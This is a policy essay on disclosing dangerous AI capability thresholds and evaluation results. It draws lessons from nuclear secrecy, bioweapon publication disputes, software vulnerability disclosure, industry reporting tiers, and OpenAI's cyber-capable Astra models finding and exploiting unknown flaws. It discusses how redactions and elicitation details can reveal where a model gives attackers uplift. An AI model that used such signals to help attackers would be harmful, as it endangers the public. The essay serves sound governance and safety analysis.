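Inspectors can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing what remains, but a similar check can't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. A model's measured ability also depends on how people use it, as the effect of larger token budgets on the simulated network attack showed, whereas a quantity of plutonium weighs the same whoever measures it. The nearest equivalent to weighing plutonium is counting the chips that developers use for training, but this has the weaknesses of any compute threshold, and a thief may need far fewer chips to run a finished model than its developer needed to train it.

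The scarcity of nuclear material also limits the harm from publishing a threshold. Someone who learns that the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms still has to obtain the plutonium, which usually requires a reactor and a plant to process its fuel. Only a few governments could act on the number, and they have physicists who could estimate it themselves. But someone who learns which AI model can carry out a network attack may need only an account with the developer, or a copy of the model if its weights are public. Publishing how close a model is to a cyber threshold could therefore help many more people than publishing the significant quantity does.

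This gives governments a better reason for secrecy in AI than the IAEA has, and the cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified. But an attacker would gain more from a model's test results than from the threshold. The IAEA can publish its threshold while keeping inspectors' findings at a particular plant confidential, and an AI regulator could do the same.

Secrecy was also easier to organise in 1940. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office, so Breit could reach most of the field with a few letters. AI researchers can post their work online without asking anyone. They also lack a common enemy like the one that changed Lawrence's mind. Companies competing for customers are more like the French in 1939, who feared that others would publish first and take the credit and the money.

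Some of the physicists' methods could still be useful. Szilard and Breit both tried to protect scientists who kept quiet, by recording the date of each discovery and promising to publish it later. Szilard also suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication. Wasil and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which companies would store sensitive findings in private repositories that record when each finding was made. An evaluator could use such a repository to prove that it had predicted a danger before an attack, without having revealed the danger to the attacker.

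Such a delay could be much shorter for AI than for nuclear weapons. A critical mass is fixed by physics, so knowing it stays useful to a bomb-maker indefinitely. An estimate of how much a particular model helps hackers may lose most of its value to them once companies have fixed the relevant software and better models are available. A government that classified the estimate for decades, as the US did with Reines's, would keep it from historians and critics long after it had stopped being useful to hackers.

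## What biology and computer security withheld and what followed

Many nuclear secrets were easier to keep because only a few governments could build the weapons. Thousands of laboratories and companies can make dangerous discoveries in biology or computer security, and specialists in the two fields handle them in opposite ways. Security researchers expect to read the details of a flaw in widely used software within months of its discovery, while biosecurity specialists would often prefer that nobody mention a dangerous possibility. The record of both fields offers some evidence on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

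### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that they had engineered an unusually lethal mousepox virus. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the virus killed all the ordinary mice, vaccinated or not, and 60% of mice with genetic resistance. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so other scientists worried that a similar change could help smallpox escape its vaccine.

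Lewis and colleagues describe the argument that followed. The Australian government thought publication was safer, because another team might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution said the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, skilled attackers learned little from the paper that they could not have worked out themselves.

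Nobody is known to have used the mousepox result in an attack. Some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, and with prompting work on smallpox drugs. The US approved the first such drug in 2018, 17 years after the paper, and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 probably did more than the paper to get it funded. Even if the warning helped, defenders needed many years to act on it.

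The next dispute was much more public. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza might spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 did not pass easily from person to person, but it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* mentions an objection that these counts missed mild cases and so overstated the death rate.

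The two papers, submitted to *Science* and *Nature*, went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, but it had no legal power to enforce this. Scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

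By then the idea was already public. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how the press seized on Fouchier's remark that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The board could still protect the details, and it wanted researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to receive them. But nobody could arrange this because, as board member Ken Berns explains in *One Study, Two Paths*, there was no good international system for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

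The board met again in March to consider revised papers, along with non-public epidemiological information and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

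| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | No, because the mutated viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes, because they appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of animal and human viruses and the choice of vaccines | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and existing monitoring could not detect a highly contagious strain in time |
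| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage it | It was essential, but the benefits of publication were unlikely to come soon |

The two camps had read the same manuscript and disagreed about how dangerous its viruses were. The majority later thought the board's first decision had overestimated the danger. A small panel of experts who receive the confidential derivation of an AI threshold could just as easily split over what it means, or agree on the wrong answer. All 18 voting members agreed that governments needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Without one, the board had to choose between releasing the findings to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone.

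Both papers came out in the middle of 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes what the government did next. Influenza researchers had voluntarily paused similar experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. From 2013, the US health department reviewed the most worrying proposals before deciding whether to fund them, and one condition for funding was that researchers expected to share the results widely. This moved the main decision from publication to funding, when the government could still prevent the dangerous information from being produced. Later versions of the policy, up to 2024, still covered only government-funded research. A similar rule for AI would miss most work on frontier models, because companies pay for it themselves.

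*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) observes that scientists had become more worried about laboratory accidents than about terrorists reading journals. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either bird flu paper, and nobody has measured how much the papers improved the monitoring of new strains.

### The warning that al-Qaeda noticed

The best-documented example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief on 15 April 1999. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer he bought in Kabul, and *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces much of the text. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to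 make.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. After the US invasion of Afghanistan, a photograph of this scene was allegedly found there.

The message is good evidence that public alarm influenced al-Qaeda's choice of weapon, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the explanation. It is much weaker evidence that the alarm gave al-Qaeda its interest in weapons of mass destruction. Terrorism Monitor's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* cites court testimony that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. Harmouch (2026) finds that its leaders regarded acquiring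 such weapons as an obligation years before 2001. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced their interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. American warnings may therefore have directed an existing interest towards biological weapons.

The project that followed began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when US-led forces arrived in 2001. Experts still disagree about how close the group came to making a weapon. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the anthrax project sophisticated and argues that al-Qaeda meant to use it for mass murder in the US, while Pita and Gunaratna stress how hard such a weapon is to make, even for government programmes.

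Cohen's warning had made the weapon sound easier to make than it was. Al-Zawahiri seems to have realised this, since the same message recommends finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. Public alarm gave him the idea but not the skill. Alarm about AI could also point to a source of the skill, because a company that announces that its model can give novices expert help with a biological weapon is telling people like al-Zawahiri where they might find that help.

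Publicity does not necessarily produce many capable attackers, though. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, killed five and received enormous coverage. Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* concludes that they inspired numerous hoaxes but no overall increase in bioterrorism. Most of the people who copied the letters either wanted only to frighten someone or could do no more than that. This is somewhat reassuring about the average reader of a frightening report, but the break-even calculation for publishing a derivation depends on a very small number of unusual readers.

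### Publishing a danger before it exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them. JCVI, a genomics institute, says scientists are at least a decade away from being able to make them.

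Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Technical report on mirror bacteria* why they went public. Creating mirror bacteria within ten years would take many skilled scientists, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised suppliers, on the scale of the Human Genome Project. A terrorist group could not do this alone, but well-meaning scientists and funders might unwittingly do most of it. A public warning reaches the people whose help an attacker would need and gives the attacker very little that is useful in the near term. The team includes Kevin Esvelt and Gregory Lewis, who have both argued for restraint in disclosing biological hazards, so people who generally favour secrecy can still support publication in a particular case.

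Scientists had previously seen mostly the attractions of mirror life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes an earlier proposal that mirror organisms would be safe to experiment with because they would not interact with ordinary life. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass, who build artificial cells, write that they now think mirror bacteria are not worth the risk.

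Governments responded quickly. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts met under the UK's chief scientific adviser in January 2025 and that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations that September. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) find a consensus that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh any benefits. Both were founding members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and they find it reassuring that this debate is happening well before anyone has done a dangerous experiment, unlike the debate about bird flu.

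The danger described in the warning is still uncertain. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that mirror microbes might already exist undetected, in which case other life may be able to cope with them, though they know of no evidence for this. At two symposia in Japan, scientists, social scientists and artists discussed the calls for strict regulation. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that they accepted the need for safety but wanted rules based on evidence and open discussion. Nobody will know for years whether the warning has worked, because anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to wait until the technology existed.

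The mirror-life warning is close to a published capability threshold. In it, scientists described an ability that nobody should acquire, explained the harm that would follow and asked other scientists to stop well before reaching it. They did not need to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, because they thought the possible harm was vast and the benefits were available in safer ways. AI developers rarely have such an easy choice. The ability to find software flaws, for example, is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

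### Publishing a warning but not the data

Researchers have also tried to publish a danger while withholding details that would help someone exploit it. In 2022 a team showed that a model for designing medicines could be used to search for poisons. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that the team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right. The team published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail.

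That decision kept a ready-made list from readers, but they could still learn the main lesson, which was how easily someone could redirect the software. A chemist with similar tools might repeat the search without the team's help. In Bostrom's terms, the researchers withheld the data hazard and accepted the idea hazard so that other developers would take precautions.

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of a weakness that had a better chance of being fixed. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues examined the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of the software no longer recognised the DNA that encodes them. The team worked on computers and did not make the proteins.

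The researchers borrowed their response from computer security. Before announcing the problem, they told suppliers and government officials about it and helped software makers improve their products. After the upgrades, the software caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. An attacker can learn from the published figure that a few designs would still get through, but not which ones.

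The sensitive data and code are available only through managed access. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, checks who is asking and why, and sorts the material into tiers by hazard. A laboratory that wants to confirm the results can apply for the data, so the journal doesn't have to release them to everyone. This is roughly what the NSABB had asked for in 2012. The arrangement needs an organisation to run it for as long as the data remain dangerous, a job no agency wanted during the bird flu dispute.

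### How software researchers came to use deadlines

Until the early 1990s, people who found a flaw in software usually reported it privately to the company that made it. The company could ignore the report, since its customers did not know about the flaw. Frustrated researchers began to publish the full details, often including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. This practice became known as full disclosure.

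In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing the details of software flaws "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people behind that year's destructive computer worms. Supporters such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied that companies fixed flaws promptly only when publication embarrassed them, and that secrecy left customers unable to protect themselves. Both sides had a point, and most researchers eventually settled on a compromise.

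In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately to the company responsible for the product and sets a date for publishing it, whether or not the company has fixed it by then. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, has generally allowed 45 days since 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, has allowed 90 days since 2014. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days after any fix made within the 90 days, so that users can install it.

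The deadline keeps the details from attackers for a while without letting the company keep them secret forever. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021, and companies fixed 93% of them. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These figures come from the team that sets the deadline, and companies might have become faster anyway. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

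Disclosure also helps attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected people from the few attackers who already knew about the flaws. Once the flaws were public, other attackers could use them too, and the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

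Attackers now act much faster as well. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time they took to start exploiting a flaw after its patch came out fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. But organisations needed about 55 days to install half of the available patches for important flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*.

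The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the weaknesses of both secrecy and patching. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret to use for spying. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, attackers used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. The victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch released two months earlier.

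### Who is faster, the repairer or the attacker?

The two fields differ largely because a software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, while a vaccine or drug usually takes years to develop. Researchers deciding whether to publish can ask whether defenders will be able to fix the weakness before attackers can use it. If not, they have to compare the harm done before a fix is ready with the harm attackers would do in secret if nobody published.

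The size of the gap can be estimated for software. Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 computers and their owners repair half of the remaining machines every H days. If attackers start on day A, the total exposure after that, in computer-days, is:

100,000 × (H ÷ 0.693) × 2^(−A/H)

The table uses Mandiant's and Verizon's figures as rough inputs and adds an invented case in which owners install the patch much faster.

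| Attackers start after | Owners fix half of the remaining computers every | Exposure (million computer-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 55 days | 3.6 |
| 5 days | 55 days | 7.5 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 0.4 |

The attackers' greater speed roughly doubles the exposure, but faster patching would then cut it by about 95%. Phone and browser makers who install updates automatically can therefore publish with much less risk than the maker of a scanner that hospitals are reluctant to restart.

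Nobody can update human immune systems in the same way. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and laboratories began designing vaccines almost at once. Even with this exceptionally fast response, the UK did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine until December, and most people in the world waited much longer. Publishing the details of a new pandemic virus before anyone had a vaccine would give an attacker at least several months to use them.

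Some weaknesses in computers are almost as hard to repair. In mid-2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor design flaws. They kept the details private until January 2018, more than twice as long as Project Zero usually allows. Software updates reduced the danger, but some of it remained until people bought new chips. Conversely, people can quickly fix some weaknesses in biology, such as the gaps in DNA screening software. The test therefore has to be applied to each finding, not to a whole field.

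Secrecy can delay a fix. Lewis and colleagues point out that when the discoverers of the new botulinum toxin withheld its sequence, they also limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin. This probably did little harm, because an existing antitoxin worked. If the toxin really had been untreatable, hiding the sequence from everyone could have preserved attackers' advantage. Managed access is most useful in such cases, because it lets the people developing the fix see the details while keeping them from most others.

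### Cases that nobody hears about

Most of the evidence from biology consists of a few famous disputes, which are not typical. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats the bird flu papers as an exceptional case. Journals have published many biological findings without public argument, and nobody knows how many of them helped an attacker or a vaccine developer.

It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the bird flu papers had not been published. About 14 years have passed since they appeared, apparently without an attack based on them. If the papers had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of no attack in that time would still be about 87%. The record therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of 1%, which would be far too high for a possible pandemic.

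Secrecy is hardest to judge when it succeeds, because its effects would not appear in a history of information hazards. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, these researchers may have prevented a disaster or merely discarded a harmless virus. They may also have left other scientists to repeat the experiment with less care.

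Computer security has much better data than biology, since attacks are frequent and software can record them on millions of machines. But these data mostly describe ordinary crime. They can show that a deadline speeds up patches or that attacks increase after publication, but they are little help in estimating the chance that one disclosed flaw will bring down a country's power grid. In both fields, the evidence is weaker for catastrophes than for smaller incidents, which makes it hard to use in setting a threshold for catastrophic harm.

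### Applying the test to AI thresholds

An AI threshold differs from a software flaw, and publishing one does not give anyone a patch to install. But when an evaluator finds that a model has reached a threshold, someone may be able to add safeguards, and how quickly depends mainly on who controls the model.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten filters, close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model for every user at once. This is faster than most software repairs because users do not have to do anything. An evaluator who finds a way past such a model's safeguards should therefore tell the company first and publish later. A company that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so defenders have to rely on outside protections, such as DNA screening and vaccines against biological threats, or more secure software against cyberattacks. A detailed report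 on a dangerous open model would help attackers immediately and might continue to help them for years.

Evaluators could also copy computer security's disclosure deadlines. An outside evaluator that concludes a released model has reached a cyber threshold could give the developer 90 days to add safeguards, then publish the conclusion even if the developer objected. The developer would have time to reduce the danger but could not suppress the result. For biology, the evaluator would have to apply the deadline only to the conclusion and keep the pathways and test answers out of the report, because releasing those details would harm people if the developer had not made the model safe or could not do so.

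Project Zero has tested an even earlier form of notice. In July 2025 it began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product were affected and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw. It aimed to alert other companies that build on the affected product, so they could prepare to pass on the fix. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it had reported a cyber concern about a particular model. This would attract hackers to the model, and a shorter delay would be sensible if the developer could respond in days. Naming an open model that raised a biological concern might reveal too much.

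The derivation of a threshold is better suited to managed access. An organisation like IBBIS could let a vaccine developer see the pathway that worried the company, give an economist only the assumed number of attackers, and refuse people with no good reason to ask. Outsiders could then find mistakes without receiving a complete plan. But someone would have to judge what counts as a good reason, and a company that paid for the service might press the organisation to turn critics away.

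Timing may matter more than any of these arrangements. If developers publish a capability threshold two years before a model reaches it, attackers have nothing to use yet, while DNA suppliers, hospitals and software companies have two years to prepare. If they publish it on the day they release the model, attackers and defenders start at the same time, and in biology the attackers are likely to be faster. The mirror-life scientists had at least a decade of lead time. AI developers who wait for precise estimates may use up most of the time in which they could safely give a warning.

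## How AI evaluation reports handle dangerous results

Each time developers release a frontier model, they publish the results of its safety tests in a report called a system card or model report, and they have to decide how much to disclose. Most results are harmless to publish, but a few could help an attacker, for example by revealing that a model gives expert advice on a dangerous virus and rarely refuses.

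### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed sorting the results of biological tests by who should see them. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* grew out of discussions among member companies. Under the proposal's precautionary approach, a developer shares a detail more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

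| Tier | Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; general methods; methods for public tests; participants' expertise; models tested*; sample tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; results on public tests; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed results and their interpretation*; techniques for improving the model's performance* |
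| 3 | Responsible parties, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of the model*; training data; private test sets |

An asterisk marks information that a developer might share more or less widely depending on the result.

Under this scheme, the public would learn what a company set out to test, roughly how it did so and how well the model scored. Trusted networks would also see the full threat model, which is the main basis for deriving a threshold. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep even the threat model mostly private.

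Secrecy in the third tier can be temporary. The Forum suggests that a company might share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. That is about four times Project Zero's 90 days, which seems reasonable because defenders need longer in biology.

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques, which are the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full abilities. Many wanted them published. A low score means little unless evaluators tried hard to get a high one, but attackers could use the same techniques. The Forum suggests publishing how many hours evaluators spent and their general approach, and sharing the rest privately.

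The Forum's advice on naming models is harder to follow. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. But it also advises against naming a model if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. A company that finds such a weakness in a model it has already released could cite either recommendation.

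### More detail for safe models, less for dangerous ones

Eight of the Forum's 18 categories have an asterisk, so a reader may get a very different report depending on what the test found. The Forum says some experts want more transparency in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Such claims should be checked closely because a company may use them to justify lighter safeguards. The details are also less useful to an attacker if the model can't help. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk.

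This is sensible advice for any one report. But once readers know that developers follow it, they can learn from what is missing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers think a new model has a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold. Developers redact the details for 90% of the models that have crossed and, for commercial or other reasons, for 30% of those that have not. Out of 100 such models, 20 have crossed, and 18 of those have redacted reports. Of the 80 that have not crossed, 24 have redacted reports. The chance that a model with a redacted report has crossed is therefore:

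18 ÷ (18 + 24) = 43%

A full report would instead lower the estimate to about 3%. Developers could remove the signal by redacting equally often in both cases, which would keep the estimate at 20% whatever they published. The table compares the original rule with two versions of this approach.

| Redaction rule | Full reports per 100 models | Full reports on models that have crossed | Chance that a model with a redacted report has crossed |
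|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if crossed, 30% if not | 58 | 2 | 43% |
| 90% of all models | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 30% of all models | 70 | 14 | 20% |

Redacting 90% of all reports would protect the dangerous results as well as before, but it would also redact 48 reports that would otherwise be complete, all of them on models that had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders would lose the evidence behind most claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Redacting 30% would keep more reports complete but publish the details of 14 dangerous models instead of two.

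A reader's estimate depends only on the ratio between the two redaction rates:

Odds after a redaction = odds before × (redaction rate if crossed ÷ redaction rate if not)

In the first example, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and triple to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. A redaction would reveal more if the company had nearly always published its results. If it redacted only 5% of its reports on models that had not crossed the threshold, a redaction would raise the estimate to 82%. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon therefore has a reason to start withholding harmless results now.

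A redaction can suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but this matters less if the company announces the crossing itself. Readers may still learn from the redaction where the danger lies. A company that publishes its model's scores for four stages of a biological attack and removes the fifth has probably revealed the stage where the model helps most. It could avoid this by deciding before the test which kinds of detail to withhold whatever the result, such as the names of pathogens and the steps of laboratory procedures. The Forum's ten categories without an asterisk already follow such a fixed rule.

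The Forum's advice also leaves a gap for companies that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such a company is not claiming that the model lacks the capability, so it has no special duty to explain itself. If it treats the model as dangerous as a precaution, it can also withhold the evidence as too dangerous to publish, even though that evidence may be weak.

### The same questions whatever the result

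A developer could instead answer a standard set of questions about every test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed such a standard in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

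- **Relevance to the threat:** which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would suggest danger or safety, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who wrote the marking scheme and how graders applied it.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities.
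- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how human experts did on the same test, or another way to interpret the score.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, which results would have changed its mind, how long its staff had to consider them and whether anyone disagreed.

The last group also includes forecasts. A developer should predict how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if it is releasing the weights. For full credit, it must also estimate when one of its models might reach an important threshold. These forecasts could give DNA suppliers and health agencies time to prepare without revealing to an attacker how to use the current model.

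Reviewers give one point for each criterion that a company meets and half a point for each that it partly meets. The points measure only the quality of the reporting. A company could get full marks for a badly designed test or a dangerous model if it gave readers enough information to notice the problem.

A company may omit a sensitive detail without losing points if it confirms in its report that it has given the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. Often the company can remove just part of a passage. In an invented sample, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but reveal that the steps ran to about 600 words and that the question was roughly average in difficulty. Readers can see that the model had to produce a long technical procedure, but they don't learn any of the steps.

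The outside statement reduces the need to trust the company, but it doesn't solve the signalling problem. If companies need these statements mainly for dangerous results, readers will interpret a statement much as they would a redaction. A company could prevent this by having an outsider check the sensitive details of every model it tests. Four of the standard's eight authors work for METR or SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, so their employers could benefit from more demand for outside checks, although government institutes could also do them.

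### What three companies left out in 2025

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, used it to compare reports that companies had published before it existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. Other companies had either published no report on their flagship models or included too little about biology to compare.

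| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for a test on biological risks |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The totals vary because some criteria are alternatives, such as describing human graders or describing automated ones. Between them, the three companies fully satisfied eight of the 23 criteria and partly satisfied another eight. None even partly satisfied the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and specifying which results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

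Some of these omissions may have been deliberate. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies might have feared a sample question would reveal something dangerous or leak into training data. Companies might also have withheld elicitation methods because these can help attackers and may be commercially valuable. But these reasons do not explain many of the other gaps.

Google DeepMind, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test. The expert scores were already public, so leaving them out kept nothing from attackers and only made it harder for ordinary readers to see how capable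 the model was.

A small detail of method can affect an evaluation's results, as in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but not how it might have affected the result.

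Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers could not tell whether a high score meant that Claude Opus 4 could recall facts or plan an attack. One question with the dangerous parts removed would have helped, with little risk of contaminating the test.

The scores are a baseline for 2025 rather than a guide to current practice. Reed and colleagues accept that others could apply the criteria differently, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the overall impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

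### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In 2026, OpenAI published more about one dangerous cyber result than the Forum's advice on biology would suggest. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

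OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into complete attacks.

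OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system, explaining that it was reporting the two flaws from the earlier test to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could confirm that the flaws were real and fix them before criminals learned the details, but other readers had no way to check the company's claim.

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, but there may have been others. Readers who don't know which products Astra defeated, or how many it failed to defeat, can't check whether OpenAI applied "many" fairly, which is an important part of the decision. OpenAI could have published the number of systems it tested and the proportion that Astra broke into without naming any of them.

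Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. This is Altman's account of a private process, and officials may have accepted the safeguards without confirming that OpenAI had measured the model's abilities correctly.

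The August warning came 27 days before OpenAI began to release Astra. Organisations take about twice that long to install half of their important patches, and they could not learn from the warning what to patch. But they could learn that patching was about to become more urgent. If OpenAI had waited until it had enough evidence to declare that Astra was over the threshold, organisations would have had two days' notice before the release began.

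OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises the cyber results in the model's system card. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on a test built from browser flaws disclosed between June and August, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of that gain could come from contamination, because the flaws had been public for at least two months by November. Readers would need to know when the newer model's training data ended to judge whether it does.

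Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One was in a popular mobile operating system, which the company left unnamed while responsible disclosure was under way. No model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI usefully published this failure alongside its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical level. The two results may be compatible, since Irregular's hardest challenges could be tougher than the products Astra had defeated in OpenAI's tests. But outsiders can't compare them without knowing what the model attacked in each case.

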